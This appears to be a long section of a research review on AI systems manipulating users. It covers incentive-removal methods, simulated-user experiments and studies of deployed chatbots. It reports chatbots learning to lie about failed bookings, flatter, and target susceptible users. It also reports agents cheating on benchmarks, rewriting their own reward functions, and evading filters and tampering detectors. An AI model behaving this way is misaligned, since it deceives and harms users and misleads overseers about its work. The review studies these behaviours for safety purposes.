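*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes removing an incentive from hiding it. Designers can remove it by limiting what a system can do to people, or hide it by having the system plan with a causal model that is wrong about its effects on them. Path-specific objectives hide the incentive, so changing people still improves results in the real world. If a company trained ten path-specific recommenders and kept whichever got the most actual clicks, it would favour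 the one whose side effects on people raised clicks the most.

### Forbidding any departure from natural change

A stricter rule would forbid side effects as well. The constrained real-time objective of Carroll and colleagues is their real-time objective restricted to policies that leave the person's natural development unchanged:

> maximize *U*<sub>RT</sub> subject to *P*(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>*H*−1</sub> | π) = *P*(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>*H*−1</sub> | π<sub>noop</sub>)

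This rule forbids the panda posts however many clicks they would get, and allows the cat posts if they leave users unchanged. It also forbids changing people for the better. If Bob had a 40% chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist without the AI, the rule, taken literally, would forbid the AI from lowering that chance even to 39.9%. A system that controls room temperature might comply, but one that talks to people could rarely do anything useful without breaking the rule.

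### Looking only one step ahead

Designers could instead make the system ignore the future and pick whatever the person's current self would score highest for the present step. Such a system leaves an unconverted Bob alone, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when they meet, it keeps him one. It also picks clickbait for the trusting reader. One-step scoring therefore removes the reward for changing people slowly, but not for influence that raises the score immediately, and it makes the system worse at any task that requires planning.

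Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to recover some of the lost foresight. Their agent still optimizes one step at a time, but its score for a step has two parts:

> score = immediate reward + approval

The approval comes from an overseer, a person or program that estimates how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base its approval on what the action actually achieves, because an agent could then earn approval by manipulating the outcome.

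They prove that such an agent has an instrumental control incentive on the present state and on the reward and approval for the present step, but not on any later state or reward. It gains nothing by manipulating someone now to win their approval at a later step. But it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action, and they say the method cannot prevent flattery within a single response.

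The method can also make an agent less capable, because it learns only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled top players, who recognized it as brilliant only after the game. An overseer who rated each move as it was played would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept this loss of capability in order to avoid harmful plans that nobody understands, but they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

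### Letting every version of the person refuse

Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD rule permits only policies that no version of the person rates below inaction. They call such a policy π unambiguously desirable:

> *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every θ in Θ,

where *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) is the total reward that version θ would expect if θ judged every step. The system then picks from these policies one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other policy among them is better for one version and at least as good for all the rest.

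The rule can permit real help. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, someone is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present person that staying stuck is worst. An AI may therefore encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which one, and applying it doesn't require comparing points between different versions of the person.

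Such agreement is easy to lose. Over ten steps, the original Bob gives inaction 100 points. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories on *k* of those steps, he gives the plan

> 10 × (10 − *k*) − 100 × *k* = 100 − 110*k*

Even one conspiracy theory lowers his total to −10, so he rejects every plan that includes any. That leaves only inaction, which always passes because it can't be worse than itself. The converted Bob scores ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but he can only reject plans that he considers even worse.

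The rule also gives a veto to versions of a person who may never exist. In Carroll and colleagues' model, Θ contains every cognitive state that some policy could produce. If an AI could make the future cook hate all work, that version of the cook could veto the encouragement, even though the AI has no plan to create it. A more capable system could produce more versions of a person, and each additional version can only shrink the set of permitted actions.

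Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend inaction in most real situations. They argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers have to decide which kinds to allow.

### Tutors and therapists

Doing nothing is especially unhelpful when a system's purpose is to change people. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which may be built mainly to influence people in good ways. The table applies each rule to a tutor and a therapist.

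| Rule | AI tutor | AI therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective, with the whole mind delicate | Gains nothing when the pupil learns | Gains nothing when the client recovers |
| No departure from natural change | May not change what the pupil cares about | May not speed up recovery |
| One-step scoring | Gives the answer if the pupil wants it now | Soothes the client and avoids painful subjects |
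| One-step scoring with approval | Sets exercises if a teacher rates them highly | Follows a plan that a clinician approves, but gains if the plan looks better than it is |
| Every version must accept | Stops if any possible version of the pupil would rather not have lessons | Stops if any possible version of the client sees no point in treatment |

Designers could make the path-specific tutor useful by rewarding knowledge of algebra, which a test can measure, and treating only the pupil's interests and self-esteem as delicate. The tutor would then gain nothing by frightening the pupil into studying, but it would also gain nothing by making algebra enjoyable, which good teachers try to do. And because pupils often come to like a subject as they get better at it, the tutor would face the same prediction problem as the game with the mace.

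The mind of a therapist's client is harder to divide up, because treatment is supposed to change the client's moods and beliefs. To reward a therapist for improving them, designers would have to say which moods and beliefs are better. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to avoid that kind of judgement.

One of Kanwal and Tran's five constraints, inner coherence, might seem to suit therapy. It restricts how much conflict a system may allow over time between a person's layers of preference, such as passing wants and lasting values:

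> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> *D*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>, *s<sub>t</sub>*) ≤ ε

Here *D* measures how strongly the layers conflict over what to do at step *t*, given the person's preferences θ<sub>*t*</sub> and situation *s<sub>t</sub>*. The factor γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict the designers will tolerate.

Suppose a client drinks heavily and also wants to be a good father. A therapist could reduce the conflict by helping him stop drinking or by persuading him to care less about his children. The formula does not distinguish between these changes, but the client probably could if the therapist asked him before treatment began.

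## Experiments with simulated users and tampered measurements

Theory can show when changing people would raise a system's score, but a system that learns by trial and error may never discover this. Experiments can test whether it does. Most use simulated people, partly because releasing a system to see whom it manipulates would be unethical. The experimenters decide in advance how the simulated people can change, so the results can show whether a training method finds and uses a weakness, but not how common that weakness is among real people.

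### Recommenders that shift their audience

A recommender can predict clicks better by learning what users like or by making users more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learner would make users more predictable even though its designers had set it to ignore the future. In one of their tests, an agent plays a game against its own previous move.

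| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point at the next step. An agent that maximizes only its present reward should always defect. If it cooperates, it fails the test, because it is acting as though it were trying to increase its future reward.

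Agents with ordinary training almost always passed. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. No learner looks ahead, but one that cooperates puts itself in a better position for later steps, so it scores higher at the next comparison and gets copied. Q-learning, a standard method, failed in three of five runs even without this selection. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation earn 0 points after cooperation and defection earn −0.5 after defection. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting. Scoring only the present step was one of the proposed ways to remove an influence incentive, and these results show that a training method can bring the incentive back.

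Krueger and colleagues then built a simple simulation of a news recommender. The simulated users always become more interested in the topic of the top article, and they return more often if the article suits them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers had built drift into the simulation, so the finding is only that selection among learners can increase it.

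The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner benefits from its investments. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work for the news recommender.

Farquhar and colleagues reused the news simulation to test path-specific objectives, which score an action as though it could not affect the part of a person that designers want to protect. They used 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and ran each method with 100 random seeds. To protect users' interests, they chose which recommenders to copy during training by the clicks each would have received if those interests had stayed as they were at the start. A second version assumed that interests had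 developed as they would under random recommendations, and a third assumed that they had followed a simple rule for gradual change.

All three versions slowed the drift in interests. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty to the service kept changing as before, which the researchers intended because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good recommendations. Context swapping seemed to work at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted further.

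Random recommendations still caused some drift in users' interests, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics. Removing the incentive prevented only the drift that came from selecting recommenders for their effect on users. We can't infer from this how much drift it would prevent among real readers, because the researchers chose how quickly the simulated users' interests responded to articles.

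### What the shifted users lost

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how well a recommender's choices suit its users' earlier preferences. In their simulation, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle. Preferences start near 130°, and the researchers made users' choices less random when their preferences are near 80° or 270°. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by shifting users' preferences towards one of those points.

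The researchers trained one recommender to maximize engagement at the current step and another to maximize it over the long run. They scored users' choices against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences (a fixed reference state), and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations (an approximation to a counterfactual person). They also trained "penalized" versions of both recommenders, which gave the three scores equal weight.

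| Whose preferences judge | One-step | Long-run | One-step, penalized | Long-run, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users at the time | 5.71 | **7.49** | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Users at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | **6.21** |
| Users after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | **4.57** |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | **16.05** |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its content had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalized long-run version scored far better by both anchors and got about 30% less engagement. Its training maximized the same total used to score it, so its high total is not independent evidence that the method works. The table does show that, for these users, a company would have to give up a substantial amount of engagement to use the penalized version.

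A real company cannot look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. They then used this model to train and evaluate new recommenders. It ranked the recommenders correctly, so a company relying on it would have picked the better one. But it greatly overrated the manipulative recommender, estimating its total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalized recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52.

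The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they point out that it would not do so in every real setting.

### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

Later experiments replaced these simple users with language models that can hold a conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each of four settings, the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

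| Setting | What the experimenters built in | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Users want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and like encouragement | To encourage them |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but users cannot see this and dislike hearing about errors | To claim success, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice | Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and enjoy it if they do | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
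| Politics | Users like agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

Only some of this involves changing people. In the therapy setting, users already have a harmful wish and the chatbot approves of it. When the chatbot lies about a booking, it takes advantage of what users cannot see, as someone would by altering blood tests at the contaminated well. But when it asks whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather, it is trying to remove the wish that the failed booking would frustrate, much like the drug that stops villagers from minding their illness. In the advice setting, the chatbot steers users into a harmful action that will make them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. This result depends on the rule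 that users enjoy the action, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

It is also unrealistic for every therapy user to reward bad advice, so the researchers made most users respond well to honest advice and only a small minority respond well to encouragement. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. This approach earns the most positive ratings. If 98 of 100 users reward honesty and 2 reward encouragement, being honest with everyone earns 98 thumbs-ups, encouraging everyone earns 2, and giving each group what it rewards earns 100.

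The chatbot could tell susceptible users from the others because the experimenters had given each user a short background. Susceptible users came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users when the backgrounds did not say they were gullible. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can learn to single out a small group when some cue identifies it, but not that vulnerable people reveal themselves so reliably in real conversations.

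Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect. Even when every user in training was susceptible, the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often barely changed. When only 2% of users were susceptible, its scores were the same as the original chatbot's.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. The harmful behaviour remained even when these made up to three-quarters of the data, but the chatbot did better on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

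The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. The filter recognized harm well in the therapy and political conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter had let through.

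When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They also could not test the prediction that longer horizons make influencing the user more worthwhile. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and when they tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

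### Newer simulated audiences

Training against simulated users has since become common. The 2026 survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* treats it as a distinct training method and describes a framework by Qian and colleagues that includes persuasion exercises. If a simulated customer gives in to false urgency, an agent will earn reward for using it, whether or not real customers would.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 audience members simulated by GPT-4o-mini each chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular message, with or without the audience's comments. Another model checked the messages for misleading or harmful content, which increased in 18 of 20 comparisons.

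The increases look smaller in absolute terms. The largest, a 189% rise in disinformation in one model's social media posts, was from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The other model's disinformation rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Deception also sometimes rose with little gain in success. Under one training method, the share of the first model's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate against the untrained version rose by only 0.08 percentage points.

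El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. That supports the claim that the training improved persuasion, but the simulated audience only chose between messages and had no way to change. The experiment is evidence that optimizing for approval can make a model mislead its judges, but not that it makes a model alter their preferences.

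The results of these experiments depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found simulated users more sycophantic, more eager for a relationship and more alike than real users. Their feedback also developed differently over several turns. These errors could bias an experiment in either direction. If simulated users are too fond of flattery, manipulation would look more rewarding than it is. An experiment whose users are too similar would miss weaknesses that only a few real people have.

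Developers can also train simulated users to resist manipulation. *UserLM-R1* (2026) tests its simulated users against an agent that uses false urgency, sunk costs and misleading arguments to make them abandon their goals or accept a worse deal. Training a chatbot with users who withstand these tactics would reward it less for using them. But if real people are easier to persuade than the simulated ones, later training on real people's ratings would reward the tactics again.

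### Detecting a tampered measurement

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied tampering with instruments rather than people. They built four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something is true. In some examples, every measurement is positive even though the thing is false. A detector has to find these examples without labels that reveal the truth in the difficult cases.

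One set consists of short computer programs based on the example of the guarded diamond. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, and then a "protector" and a "robber" change the vault's contents or the code that describes them. The program then checks how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one case, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass.

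The other sets use stories, edited texts and computer code. In the stories, an AI has to reach a profit target but sometimes plans to fool the auditor. GPT-4 judges what the auditor would find and whether the money is really there. In the code examples, a function can pass all its tests and still be wrong. For instance, a function meant to add two numbers might only double the first, and it would still pass if the tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

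Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in the models' internal activity. One of their better methods uses cases where the measurements disagree. If the vault looks hard and shiny but its description doesn't mention a diamond, something has probably interfered with some of the checks. The researchers train a simple classifier to distinguish the internal activity in these cases from the activity in easy, trustworthy ones. They then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree, hoping that successful tampering produces similar internal activity.

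Each method's score was how often it rated a genuine success above a fake one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The method based on disagreement did best on the stories and beat simple baselines on the edited texts, but it scored well below a detector trained on the true answers. On the diamond task, four methods beat the baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the trained detector. On the code examples, the simple baselines beat the new methods.

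The researchers scripted this tampering rather than observing an AI do it. They wrote 105 templates for the vault programs and told GPT-4 to include deception in some of the stories. In two of the four sets, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence, which they think makes those sets much less realistic. The benchmark tests whether a detector can find known kinds of tampering, not whether trained systems will tamper or what methods they would choose. In *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the project, the team calls the task a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows about the diamond.

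Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, later trained several classifiers that all fit the benchmark's trustworthy examples, and trained them to disagree confidently about the new examples on which they already disagreed most. Ideally, one classifier learns "the diamond is there" and another learns "the checks pass". A few correctly labelled new examples can then show which is which. This did about as well on the benchmark as other methods, without using any measurements from the untrustworthy examples. But the designer has to assume a minimum rate at which the two ideas give different answers, and in tests on other data the method did badly when the real rate was lower.

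In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for unusual internal activity in models deliberately given behavioural quirks. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but need to improve before they are used when the stakes are higher.

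### Models that game the score themselves

In other experiments, the model does the gaming itself. In 2024 Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the models sometimes did so, in less than 1% of cases, even though no one had trained them to. Further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. According to the review, this is striking, but such a series of tasks may not arise in normal training.

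*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents without special training. Each task calls for honest work but contains a planted clue to a way of cheating, such as a file with the coordinates of a photograph the agent is supposed to locate by eye. Average scores across ten kinds of task ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action.

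Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions could greatly reduce cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Small differences in wording also affected how much agents cheated. In a chess task, they cheated far less when asked to show their ability against other players than when asked to beat the best chess algorithms. The researchers caution that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

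Most of this cheating is finding answers or getting forbidden help, which leaves the measuring instrument and the person unchanged. The benchmark also measures flattery by how far an agent moves a forecast towards the user's opinion or interests, but this is a change in the agent's answer. Phan and colleagues also describe an incident closer to influencing a judge. Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents had learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned, and to add excessive disclaimers because the training rewarded honesty. Unlike the planted files, this happened while a company was training its own models.

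## Observations of people using deployed systems

Real people may not change in the ways that experimenters program simulated users to change, so researchers have to study real people to learn whether a deployed system benefits from changing its users. These studies test three claims, and each needs its own evidence: that people approve of answers that harm them, that using a system changes people, and that the change raises the system's score. For example, someone who thanks a chatbot for flattering but bad advice raises its score, but may have liked flattery just as much before using it.

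### An update that was too eager to please

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

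As in the experiments with simulated feedback, the training had rewarded approval. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial on its own. User ratings were therefore probably one of several causes.

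OpenAI released the update partly because the small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went by the users' response. The episode is good evidence that people can approve of a model that serves them badly, and that a company can act on their approval. It doesn't show that the model changed anyone's tastes, because OpenAI reported no measurements of users before and after those few days.

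### Flattery about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how flattery affects people's judgement. In one experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was set up either to endorse their actions or not to. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

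In another experiment, 804 people read about a conflict and answered as if they were the person at fault. The effect on feeling in the right was about twice as large, and the effect on willingness to make amends was about three times as large. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final paper in *Science* under the same title. It covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

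These experiments support the claim that people approve of advice that misleads them, but they measured participants' intentions right after a single exchange, not whether they later apologized. The live experiment also relied on each participant's own account of the conflict, so some participants may have been in the right.

### A million and a half conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as holding inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone.

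To protect privacy, language models read and rated the conversations. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, though this is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels, from "none" to "severe".

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a delusion. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

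Signs that the harm had happened were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Some came back to say things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and many people who regret taking advice never tell the chatbot.

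Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, presumably because the signs of this harm often included regret.

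The users who adopted false beliefs resemble Bob after he converted to conspiracy theories, because they judge the conversation by beliefs that it gave them or strengthened. Most expressed no regret. As with adaptive preferences, their contentment is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong. But the high ratings don't show that users approved because their beliefs had changed. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings from the same users for a more sceptical answer, and those who enjoy having their suspicions confirmed may have done so before the conversation.

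Users' approval of disempowering answers doesn't always carry over into training. The researchers took 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models, a program trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to select the best. Choosing from more answers didn't substantially change the share of selected answers that were disempowering. This preference model didn't favour disempowering answers, though the raw user ratings would suggest it would, but it didn't reliably reject them either.

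### Changes over weeks of use

Researchers have to follow people for longer to find out whether using a system changes them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

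People who used the flattering version became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among users of the neutral version. Users of the flattering version were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent just as much time with other people. The difference in satisfaction was 0.2 standard deviations, which puts the average user of the flattering version at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group.

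The flattering and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the study's four main outcomes: how understood people felt by others, how intellectually humble they were, and how inclined they were to rate themselves above average. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that flattery could do harm. Its effects may be weaker in ordinary use.

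Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They directly adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table gives the average difference between the warm and cold versions, on scales from 0 to 100.

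| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was, over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People liked the warm versions less as they grew used to them, and came to like the cold ones more. Yet the warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager for AI companionship. Both effects peaked at moderate warmth, around 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers place the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. About 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern.

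Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month. Participants assigned to discuss emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. This may be because the political conversations helped, since the emotional group did no worse than a separate group who talked to the chatbot only once.

Personalizing a chatbot can also matter less than expected. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and some had neither. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. But everybody in the study used a chatbot, so the experiment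 can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering questions about it every day. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that asking people about their preferences can shape those preferences, which is a reason to give a comparison group the same questionnaires.

Dependence also varies with the user. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, studied loneliness, socializing and emotional dependence. According to the summary in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), dependence differed with the type of conversation and with whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent. The trial's report also cites earlier findings that even short-term use can reduce loneliness.

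### Worse off than what?

Researchers need a point of comparison to call any of these changes harmful. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as harming people if they are worse off overall than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. This is a version of the counterfactual comparative account of harm. For example, a companion that jealously discourages its user from seeing other people harms the user if a better-designed one would not have left them isolated.

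The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's well-being would be 5 without a companion, is 6 with the present one, and would be 8 with a better one. The companion has helped by 1 point on the first comparison and harmed by 2 on the second, so Knox and colleagues would call it harmful. They also say that failing to benefit someone is not harm, which is hard to reconcile with calling this companion harmful. The first comparison is more useful to a government considering a ban, and the second to a company choosing what to build. But the second requires someone to decide what "more responsibly designed" means, and a strict enough standard would make almost any product harmful.

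The trials of flattery and warmth mainly compare one chatbot design with another, so they give little information about whether people would be better off without chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without a chatbot, but its members completed only the first and last surveys. The group therefore can't serve as a comparison for the weekly results on advice and social satisfaction.

### Finding out what users would have been like otherwise

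A company's records seldom show whether its product changed the people who use it. The records cover people only while they are using the product, and people choose how much to use it. If the heaviest users of an AI companion are lonely, the companion may have made them lonely, or they may use it heavily because they were already lonely.

Following the same people over time only partly shows how chatbots affect them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Among 331 participants still using chatbots at the follow-up, the number who described companionship as part of that use rose from 173 to 217. This is a real change in those people, but the figures leave out anyone who had given up chatbots by then, and they can't show what the 331 would have done without chatbots.

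Random assignment solves much of this problem because participants don't choose what they use. But an experiment that introduces people to AI can include only new users, who are becoming harder to find. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from 625 Americans who used ChatGPT every day, mostly for practical tasks. Half went without AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day, and both groups answered the same surveys.

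Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped using AI for longer. That group also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The study found no significant effect on mood, broader well-being or hours worked. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was still there, at 0.16 standard deviations. This follow-up made it possible to distinguish a lasting change from a brief effect of the break.

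The evidence has weak points. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, against 14% of the two-week group, though the results were similar after correcting for this. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have reported less loneliness because they expected to feel less lonely. All of them had agreed to stop for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to people who would have refused.

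Having people stop using a system also can't show what they would have been like had they never started, because those who depend on it may feel worse when they stop. Zhao and colleagues found that their participants, most of whom used ChatGPT for practical purposes, felt better on average after stopping, and those who had used it for longer benefited more.

### Whether the change raises the score

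Whether a system benefits from changing its users depends on how designers score it. If they had scored the chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues on how engaging each conversation was, a month of use would have cut the warm versions' lead from 11 points to 4. If they had counted return visits, the warm versions might have gained, because people who used them were keener on AI companionship afterwards. The trial assigned versions at random, so the warmth probably caused that difference, though a single conversation had no significant effect a month later. This is the most direct evidence here that use can change people in a way that increases demand. But participants reported only an intention, which may not lead to visits. The researchers had also set the warmth themselves, so the chatbots had not learned it through training that rewarded it.

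Responding to its flattering model, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before its fuller account, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with features that people tire of, such as warmth in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But as Carroll and colleagues showed with their models of changing preferences, a longer horizon can also make slower kinds of influence worthwhile, and a system could raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people.

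Knox and colleagues describe a change that could work this way. Some users of Replika, a companion app, report guilt at the thought of abandoning their companion, and companions have reportedly said the prospect hurts them. If guilt keeps people coming back, it would raise the score of any companion trained for engagement, as the chatbot XiaoIce has been. Knox and colleagues present such causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

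A direct test would assign people to a flattering or a neutral chatbot for several weeks and then ask both groups to rate the same answers. If the group with the flattering chatbot rated flattering answers higher than the other group did, using that chatbot would have raised the score. Ibrahim and colleagues ran part of such a test. They let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the flattering one. But the participants were new and had exchanged only a few messages with each chatbot, so their choice shows what people already liked.
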